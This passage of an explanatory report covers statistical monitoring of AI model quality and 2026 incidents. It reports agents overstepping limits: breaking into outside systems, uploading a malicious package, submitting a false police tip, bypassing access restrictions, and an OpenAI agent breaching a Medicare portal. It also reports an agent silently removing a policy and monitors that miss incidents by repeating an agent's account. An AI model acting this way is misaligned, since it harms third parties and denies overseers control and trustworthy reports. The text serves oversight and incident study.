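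Hardware can provide stronger evidence. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that can prove which software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues tested one with a small model on a single GPU, and it reduced total output by less than 3% when 64 requests ran at once. But the provider has to offer this proof, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Adding up small deviations

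To monitor live traffic, a company needs to track a score, such as the share of answers that fail a check. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm on any day when the score is unusually bad. This rule catches sudden failures, but it may miss a small, lasting decline if no single day is bad enough to trigger the alarm.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

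W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when W(t) reaches h

Here z(t) is how far the day's score is above normal, in standard deviations. Subtracting the allowance k every day keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum never falls below zero.

Suppose a shop accurately scores about 1,200 conversations a day. Normally 2.0% of them fail, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The shop sets k to 0.5 and h to 4.

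| Day | Failure rate | z | Calculation | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8% | −0.5 | 0 − 0.5 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1.5 | 0 + 1.5 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.6% | −1.0 | 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.5, raised to zero | 0 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.8% | 2.0 | 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.2% | 0.5 | 2.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 | 2.5 |
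| 9 | 2.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 | 4.0, alarm |

No single day was more than two standard deviations above normal, but five slightly bad days in a row set off the alarm. The shop can also use the sum to estimate when the trouble began. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), which uses CUSUM to find malicious text inside prompts, takes the last reset to zero as its estimate. In the table, that estimate puts the change between day 4 and day 5, so the shop would know which releases to examine first.

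A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays the real ones. If the days are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution, a standard approximation gives these averages:

| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6 |
| 4 | 338 | 8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10 |

A rule that tested each day separately and had as few false alarms as the middle row would take about 25 days to detect the same rise. Other methods can't do much better than CUSUM in simple cases like this one. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, every false-alarm rate has a minimum detection delay, and CUSUM approaches it as false alarms become rare.

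In real traffic, weekend users may ask different questions from weekday users, and someone who gets a bad answer often asks again, so one failure can lead to several. Xie therefore recommends treating a product's conversations as a connected history and looking for changes in what would be expected given the past. The shop could do this simply by comparing each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. Xie also points out that the old baseline may no longer apply after a real change, and the company has to estimate a new one before it can trust the next alarm.

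A CUSUM alarm on live traffic doesn't show whether the system or the users' requests have changed, so the company should then check its fixed probes.

### Testing again every day

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% risk of a false alarm if the company runs it once, on a sample size chosen in advance. If the company tests a fresh sample every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If it instead adds each day's data to one growing sample and retests that, the risk rises more slowly, but a company that kept testing indefinitely would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

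An *anytime-valid* test keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, however often the company looks at the results. It works like a series of bets. Suppose a probe used to get "yes" and "no" equally often. A gambler starts with $1 and bets half of their current money on "yes" each time, at even odds. Each "yes" multiplies the money by 1.5, and each "no" halves it. If the model hasn't changed, the game is fair and the gambler's average wealth stays at $1.

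The test signals a change when the gambler reaches $20. Eight "yes" answers in a row would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. If the model hasn't changed, the gambler reaches $20 in at most 5% of cases. If it happened more often, gamblers who planned to stop at $20 would end up with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This argument holds no matter when or how often anyone checks the total.

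The gambler in this example would lose money if the model had started to say "no" more often. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by training a small neural network to choose the bets. The old and new versions of a model answer the same prompts, and software scores each answer on a trait such as toxicity. The network learns from earlier batches how the two sets of scores differ, then bets on the next batch.

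The test also tolerates changes too small to matter. It divides the winnings from each pair of answers by e^ε, where ε is the largest difference the company is willing to accept. Betting can then make money in the long run only if the difference is larger than ε. The company could choose ε by measuring how much the scores differ between two configurations it already considers equally good.

Richter and colleagues set the test's tolerance to zero and tried to detect models whose safety training they had partly undone. Within 2,000 answers, the test detected even the least altered versions of one Llama model almost 80% of the time, and its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

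For updates that people have to judge, *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) extends the approach to three verdicts: better, worse, or unchanged within a tolerance. A judge model helps choose which answers people label, and the company can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

### Monitoring without knowing what will change

A single series of bets suits a known update better than monitoring with no end date. During a year without changes, the gambler may lose almost everything and then take a long time to recover when a change finally comes. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid this by starting a new $1 bet with every observation and adding up the money from all the bets:

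M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λ × r(t))

Here λ is the share of the money being bet and r(t) is the latest return. To calculate the return, software scores the new text and subtracts the average score of a reference set collected before monitoring began. If the alarm is set to go off at M = 100, a false alarm takes at least 100 observations on average. A busy product reaches that number in only a few hours. A company that monitors 1,000 texts a day and accepts one false alarm every 100 days needs a threshold of 100,000. The guarantee strictly holds only for very large reference sets, but 30 texts were enough in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

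The company doesn't have to decide in advance what to score. In one version of the method, a language model reads the texts so far and proposes yes-or-no questions that might distinguish recent texts from earlier ones. The system then bets on the answers for texts that haven't arrived yet, so a spurious pattern in the old texts gives it no advantage.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on clinical notes that an AI system drafts and doctors edit at the University of California, San Francisco. They used notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. The methods that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. After the update, doctors less often had to restructure the notes or remove unnecessary text, and many rheumatologists said the drafts had improved. The hospital would therefore have had no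 reason to undo the update, even though the alarm was correct.

Companies also have to choose what counts as normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned from one another as the correct answers to some questions changed. A monitor with a baseline fixed at the start raised repeated alarms about ordinary learning. Those alarms mostly stopped when the baseline covered only the latest 200 steps. The monitor with the moving baseline easily detected an agent that shifted to giving bad answers over ten steps, but mostly missed one that did so over 800 steps, because the baseline shifted along with the agent.

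Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can escape this trade-off. A company can at least use both baselines, setting automatic alarms for sudden departures from the recent one and reviewing the model every few months against one from a year ago. That review will also pick up changes the company made on purpose, so someone has to decide which differences the release notes explain.

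## 2026: Changes in settings, prompts and routing

Statistical tests of a provider's API can't detect a fault in the harness between the API and the user. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code reported that Claude had got worse, but Anthropic quickly confirmed that its API and serving stack were working normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the reports to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products.

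| Change | Dates in 2026 | Models | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent answers |
| Clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to an old session | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy replies | Worse code |

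Some users had two of these problems at once between 26 March and 7 April, and nobody should have had any of them between 10 and 16 April. Together, the problems looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic changed the default effort setting deliberately. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, so the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the product. When users complained, Anthropic added reminders that they could choose a higher setting. Most stayed on medium, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

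Those users were right that the answers had got worse, and Anthropic's tests had predicted a small loss. The users disagreed with the company about whether the time saved was worth it. The loss may have been larger than average for people who mostly gave Claude hard problems. Claude Code sends the effort setting to the API with each request, so a company that logged its requests could have seen the value change from high to medium.

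### How the caching bug escaped notice

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made each edit. Anthropic removes cached prompts after a period of inactivity, so someone who returns to a session after an hour has to send the whole conversation uncached, which costs more. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from these sessions to make that request smaller.

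The harness should have cleared the reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If each turn produced one block of reasoning, the model should have had ten blocks by the tenth turn after the break, but it had only one. It still had a record of its earlier actions, but not most of the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic believes the bug also led to separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly. A cached prompt can be reused only up to the point where the new prompt differs from it, and removing reasoning from a conversation creates a mismatch.

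The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit and end-to-end tests, and Anthropic's staff used it without catching the bug. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, and few automated tests wait that long. A fixed probe that opened a new session each time would also have missed it.

Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and changed how messages queued on the servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

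The code was also hard to review, because the bug arose from the interaction of the harness, the API and the model's reasoning feature. When Anthropic later reran its automatic reviewer on the faulty change with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. The test covered only one known bug, and Anthropic didn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version, as OpenAI's had begun to do with Codex the previous autumn. That is sensible, but it might not have exposed this bug, because the display change hid it in the public version too. Token records would probably have been more useful. In a healthy session, most of the input comes from the cache again soon after a break. With the bug, the cached share would have stayed low. An engineer could have seen this by comparing sessions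 that had a long pause with those that didn't, without reading any conversations.

### Removing the prompt one line at a time

Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor. Before releasing it, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic shipped the instruction with the new model on 16 April.

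During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and performed *ablations*, removing individual lines from the prompt and comparing scores to measure each line's effect. In one evaluation, the length limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%, and Anthropic removed the limits in the 20 April release. They may have done harm because the model reads its own notes between tool calls to decide what to do next. Anthropic had noticed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

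Detecting a drop in the pass rate from 70% to 67% requires about 3,800 runs of each version, according to the sample-size formula used earlier for live traffic. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

Testing many lines creates false alarms, just as checking many slices of traffic does. But finding the same effect in two models makes a chance result much less likely. Anthropic didn't publish the number of lines, evaluations or runs, so outsiders can't calculate how strong its evidence was.

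According to Anthropic, the length limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. The hypothetical pass rates below show when removing one line of a prompt at a time can reveal such a problem.

| Lines in the prompt | Harmful only together | Either line harmful alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 70% |
| Line A only | 70% | 67% |
| Line B only | 70% | 67% |
| Both | 67% | 67% |

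If the two lines lower the score only in combination, removing either one from the full prompt restores it. Testing each line alone before adding it to the prompt would not have revealed the problem. But if either line is enough to lower the score, removing just one leaves the score at 67%, and neither line appears to be the cause. "Be brief" and "use at most 100 words" could easily behave this way. Engineers would have to remove both lines together, and because a prompt of 30 lines contains 435 possible pairs, in practice they would start with lines on the same subject.

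Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go out gradually, after a trial period.

Anthropic's explanation of the spring complaints is convincing because each change has a start date, an end date and a mechanism that would produce the reported symptoms. It would be stronger with figures showing that complaints fell after each fix. The company gave much of the credit to users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

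### The hidden limits on Fable 5

In the same postmortem, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degraded its models. Less than seven weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to make some of the model's answers worse.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original policy from Fable 5's system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety and abilities. If a user asked for help developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. It would do this by altering the prompt, fine-tuning a small set of weights, or using *steering vectors*, numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic expected this to affect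 about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but would not have told users when it applied to them. A customer's own records would have been little help, because the model's name would have stayed the same and each request would have ended normally. A fixed probe would have triggered the safeguard only if it covered one of the restricted subjects. Even then, the customer would have had no earlier, unrestricted answers for comparison, because the safeguard had been there since the model's release.

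Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it supported the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic had argued that the safeguard would avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service, which already prohibited using Claude to build competing models.

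The next day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes the company's explanation. Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust against people probing it for its limits. The company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with few false positives.

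Keeping a safeguard secret probably makes it harder to evade. But a legitimate researcher whose request wrongly triggered it would have looked for the fault in their own code and had no reason to report it, so Anthropic would have had trouble learning how often this happened.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, describes what replaced the hidden limits. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 at the time), and the user sees which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns the reason in a standard category. Developers can instead have flagged requests switch automatically to another model, and the response records the switch. A customer who stores these fields can check whether a decline in quality coincides with an increase in blocked or redirected requests. Anthropic warned of more false positives while it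 refined the safeguard, so such increases were likely.

### Complaints about GPT-6 Astra

快科技's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet on 15 September, reported that praise for GPT-6 Astra had given way within days to complaints that it had become less intelligent. Chinese-language users seemed to have the worst experience, and many believed that OpenAI was secretly sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere mainly had trouble connecting. The outlet suggested that a shortage of computing power or a deliberate restriction might be the cause, but offered no evidence for either.

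According to the article's headline, OpenAI had started to fix the problem. This claim was based on a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex software, released that day, which some users said had helped a little. The article contains no statement from OpenAI about a decline or a fix. An app update can change the harness or the settings it sends, but it doesn't by itself change the model or the router on the servers. If the update did help, at least part of the problem may have been in the app. Users who had heard that a fix was coming may also have judged the next answers more kindly.

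The article recommended a web page that claimed to identify the model from its answers to three random challenges. This can work in principle, because language models asked for random numbers tend to give some numbers more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ between models. But three challenges are very few, and a different system prompt or temperature could also change the answers.

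If only 5% of users were getting a weaker model, about two-thirds of the page's warnings would be false, even if it were right 90% of the time. People who got a warning would probably also be more likely to post the result.

The complaints could still have been justified. OpenAI has not officially offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so some of these users may have gone through resellers. A reseller could have substituted a cheaper model without OpenAI's involvement. Asking the same questions through an official account and the suspect one would have helped test this.

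Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI first gave the model only to business customers of its cybersecurity platform, so many paying subscribers had to wait. The people who praised Astra in its first days and those who complained a week later may therefore have been partly different groups, with different work and expectations.

OpenAI did acknowledge a problem with another model that autumn. On 27 October, it opened an incident on its status page, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), affecting three parts of its API, including the one that processes requests in batches. In the opening notice, OpenAI said only that it was investigating a "potential issue" and gave no cause. Status pages also commonly use "degraded performance" for slow or failing requests, so the notice didn't establish that the model's answers had got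 worse. Customers of that model could check the date and the list of services against their own records, but the notice can't confirm complaints about Astra from six weeks earlier.

### Did Claude sabotage its users' projects?

The hidden limits on Fable 5 came up again in November. On the 24th, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post received nearly 3 million views. Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse posted a comparison of two image models trained on his own work, one built with Claude and one with Google's Gemini Neon.

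*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes another complaint, from Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI. He wrote that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' stated skin-tone preferences and deliberately spoiled a model for estimating IQ. In the log he posted, the agent appeared to agree to add a policy on race, then removed it without telling anyone.

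Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He thought some of the reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it made for itself during a long task. In the same post, he acknowledged that Anthropic had secretly limited some AI research on Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this a mistake. Screenshots of the old system card were circulating again, so some readers may have thought the abandoned policy was still in effect.

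Anthropic had also announced a different limit on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Breunig (2026) quotes the passage in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*. During training, the company had held back some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving language model architectures and optimising kernels, the low-level routines that run on AI chips. Fable 5.2 performed at about the level of Opus 5.5 in these areas. Anthropic wrote that it had not restricted agentic coding or traditional machine-learning research, and that it did not alter these abilities while serving the model. It openly switched to Opus 5 for a few topics.

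Developers who expected Fable 5.2 to lead in everything could therefore have found a real weakness. Breunig cites an AI development benchmark on which it scored below GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. But lacking a skill is different from secretly damaging a project, and Breunig had seen no complete traces or repeatable experiments to support the accusation of damage. The tests in the last column below could provide such evidence.

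| Report | Another possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude sabotages research at every stage | The limits from training, or ordinary mistakes | Give the same tasks to Opus 5.5, which should do about as well on the restricted skills |
| Claude's image model was worse after 24,000 training steps than Gemini's after 4,000 | Different settings, or chance | Repeat both several times with the same starting code, data and number of steps |
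| Removing Claude's changes made another project run 1.6 times faster | Inefficient code | Ask several models to write the same feature, and measure the speed without knowing which wrote what |
| The agent removed a policy and didn't report it | A rule the agent had made for itself | Publish the full trace, then replay the task with that rule deleted |

Kozloski's log is the most informative of these reports, if it is accurate and complete. It would show that the agent disobeyed an instruction and hid having done so, which matters to a customer whatever the cause, but it would not show that Anthropic had trained the model to do this. Arbus's explanation doesn't rule out such incidents. He advised users to ask Claude to review and remove the rules it had made, and said Anthropic was working on the problem.

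Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that, according to Mythos 5.2's system card, the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. This is another behaviour that could look like sabotage, but a developer who sees only the missing result can't tell whether the model was unable to continue, gave up too soon or avoided the work on purpose.

A model's own explanation of what happened is poor evidence. Schirano reported that Claude would admit to a mistake when challenged. Breunig advises pretending to be angry after a model has done good work, because it will usually apologise for that too. If a model apologises just as often when it has done nothing wrong, its apology can't show whether it made a mistake. Asking the model can still be useful when its answer mentions an instruction or file that an engineer can then find in the trace.

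Breunig had a related problem in his own experiments. After he made an offhand remark or raised a question he meant to leave for later, Claude would change several settings on the next run without telling him, and he had to find the changes and repeat the work. He saw similar behaviour from GPT and GLM models, and from models with their safety restrictions removed, so a policy specific to Anthropic is unlikely to be the cause. He largely stopped the problem by instructing the model to try one change at a time and keep everything else fixed.

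## 2026: Noticing what agents did

Breunig could rerun his experiment after Claude changed settings without telling him. But an agent with internet access can also act on other people's systems, and rerunning the task doesn't undo what it did there. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned weeks or months afterward that their agents had acted on outside systems without permission.

### One step among hundreds

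Reviewers can judge most answers in a support chat by reading the conversation. To judge an agent's work, they need the whole sequence of actions, or *run*, because whether an action is alarming can depend on when the agent takes it. For example, opening a settings file is routine unless the agent does it just after a server has refused it access.

Agent runs can be very long. On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The test instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

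An agent's final answer may give no hint that it took a harmful action along the way. Suppose a company asks an agent to summarize medical spending, and in one of its 400 actions the agent copies figures from a part of a server that it had no permission to open. The summary could still be accurate and well written. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes test cases in which the harm is similarly easy to miss, such as an agent that alters a record, hides a code change or mislabels a transcript.

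At 30 seconds per action, a person would need more than three hours to read that run. Reading 20 of the 400 actions, chosen at random, would give a 5% chance of seeing the harmful one. Software can check them all, but if it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 87% of harmless 400-action runs at least once. To bring that down to 5%, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless action in 8,000.

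Rates of misbehaviour can also look smaller than they are. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found attempts to get around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). If the rate were just under 0.01% and the attempts were spread evenly, about 4% of 400-step runs would contain one. The attempts probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would lower the share of runs affected, but the figure includes only attempts that the monitoring caught.

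### Actions, permissions and effects

An ordinary trace links model calls and tool calls. To review an agent, a company also needs to know what the agent was allowed to do, what it was able to do, and what it changed outside the company's systems.

| Record | What to store | Use in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Every command, page request and form submission in order, including failures | Finding the harmful step and what led to it |
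| Permissions granted | The instructions, and any approvals with their times | Deciding whether the agent exceeded them |
| Permissions in force | The addresses, files and accounts that the agent could actually reach | Finding runs with more access than intended |
| External effects | Files created, forms sent and accounts opened, with the owner of each system | Knowing whom to notify and what to undo |

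The difference between the two kinds of permission delayed Anthropic's investigation. For its first report, on 30 July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access during a cybersecurity test. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January. A network log of each run's outside connections should have brought those transcripts into the first search, regardless of what anyone believed about the configuration.

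Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the records should go straight to storage that the agent can't alter.

### Choosing which runs people read

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

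The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million transcripts, so random sampling would have had almost no chance of finding them. Finding all four again is limited evidence that the search was thorough, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these looked like.

A small set of demanding tests needs a different approach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. Someone who read ten of the 43 runs at random would have had a 93% chance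 of seeing at least one of those nine.

For larger collections of runs, a reviewer model usually has to summarise each run so that people can decide which ones to open. A one-paragraph summary of 400 actions can easily omit the one that matters. Ordinary software can list the refused actions and external effects without interpreting them, and the summary can cite step numbers so that readers can check it.

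Summaries and reviewer models can also repeat the agent's mistaken account. Anthropic tested new offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions after a run has finished, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to the same conclusion. But when Anthropic showed individual tool results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

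A second reviewer that sees the agent's actions and results but not its explanations might therefore have caught it. This reviewer would probably raise more false alarms, because it would lack useful context, including good reasons for odd-looking actions. It makes more sense as an addition to the first reviewer than as a replacement.

Anthropic's staff had at first relied on the same explanations. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were part of the test. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. It now judged that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that Claude had acted recklessly.

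To reach that view, investigators restarted the model at a chosen step in a run, sometimes after editing the evidence in front of it, and checked whether its next actions changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, went ahead much less often when investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

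The method also showed that a good outcome can be due to luck. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. When investigators reran the model from earlier points in the run, it continued the attack in most cases. Someone who had read only the original run would have thought the model much safer than it was.

All this monitoring happens after the event, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats it separately from measures that block an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a new classifier that blocks actions. If a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier stops the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the known incidents.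 This is encouraging, though a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

A monitor can also have a gap without anyone noticing, because a lack of alarms looks like good behaviour. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Companies can look for such gaps by regularly sending each monitor planted examples it should flag.

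### Claude on real websites

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company considered much less severe than the break-ins, and sorted them into four categories. The second column below lists a record that could expose each one.

| What Claude did | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Commands sent to machines outside the task |
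| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have | Every form submission and its destination |
| Worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee | A refused request followed by a successful one for the same data |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool | The final address of each page, as well as the one requested |

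Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact". Outsiders can't check that judgement for most of the cases, because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request.

Anthropic described most of the behaviour as *persistence*, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't complete a task. Software can easily search for this. For example, it can put a run in the review queue if a refund agent is refused an order record and then gets the same record through another tool. The log has to include the reason for each failure, because an agent that retries after a timeout is usually doing what it should.

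One case became public through the people it affected. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report, explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying it might have information about one of them. A task-completion score might well have counted this as a success.

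CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police, who had not known about the tip, then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the incident more than two months after it happened. If so, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, and less than three weeks passed between discovery and notice. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

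Anthropic's two earlier searches had different targets, so neither was evidence that Claude had done nothing else it shouldn't have. The monitors Anthropic described on 31 August covered recent tests of models before their release, and Haiku 4.5 was already public. They also checked for escapes from closed test environments, whereas this task used ordinary web pages. From the search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported only incidents comparable to the break-ins, which would have excluded a false tip that ended up as spam.

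*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Cutting off access should prevent the same accident in those tests, but customers who need an agent to use the web can't do the same. They could instead require a person to approve each form before the agent submits it, at least on sites they don't own.

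### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's best-documented delay concerns a breach in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, drawn from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia.

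| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern time | What happened | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Services Australia sees the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
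| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 92 |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) therefore counts 84 days between the breach and the notice.

In July, an OpenAI agent was involved in a security incident at Hugging Face. This led OpenAI to review earlier activity, covering what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and it found the Medicare breach.

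In its email, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

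Detecting one bad run among billions is hard, so the first 54 days are easier to excuse than the 29 that followed. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The delay mattered because the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia tested for it in September, and anyone else who found it before then could have used it. A short warning in August, with details to follow, would have let the agency fix it a month earlier.

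The notice also went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. That caused a delay of about a day and a half, and the news took another week to reach the prime minister's office. A company whose agents use the web could look up a security contact for each affected organisation and follow up by telephone if nobody answers. OpenAI offered a briefing in its email, but according to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

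In the three cases with usable dates, the companies took between several weeks and about seven months to notice what had happened:

| Case | Time before the company noticed | Further time before it told those affected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | About 29 days | A review prompted by another incident |
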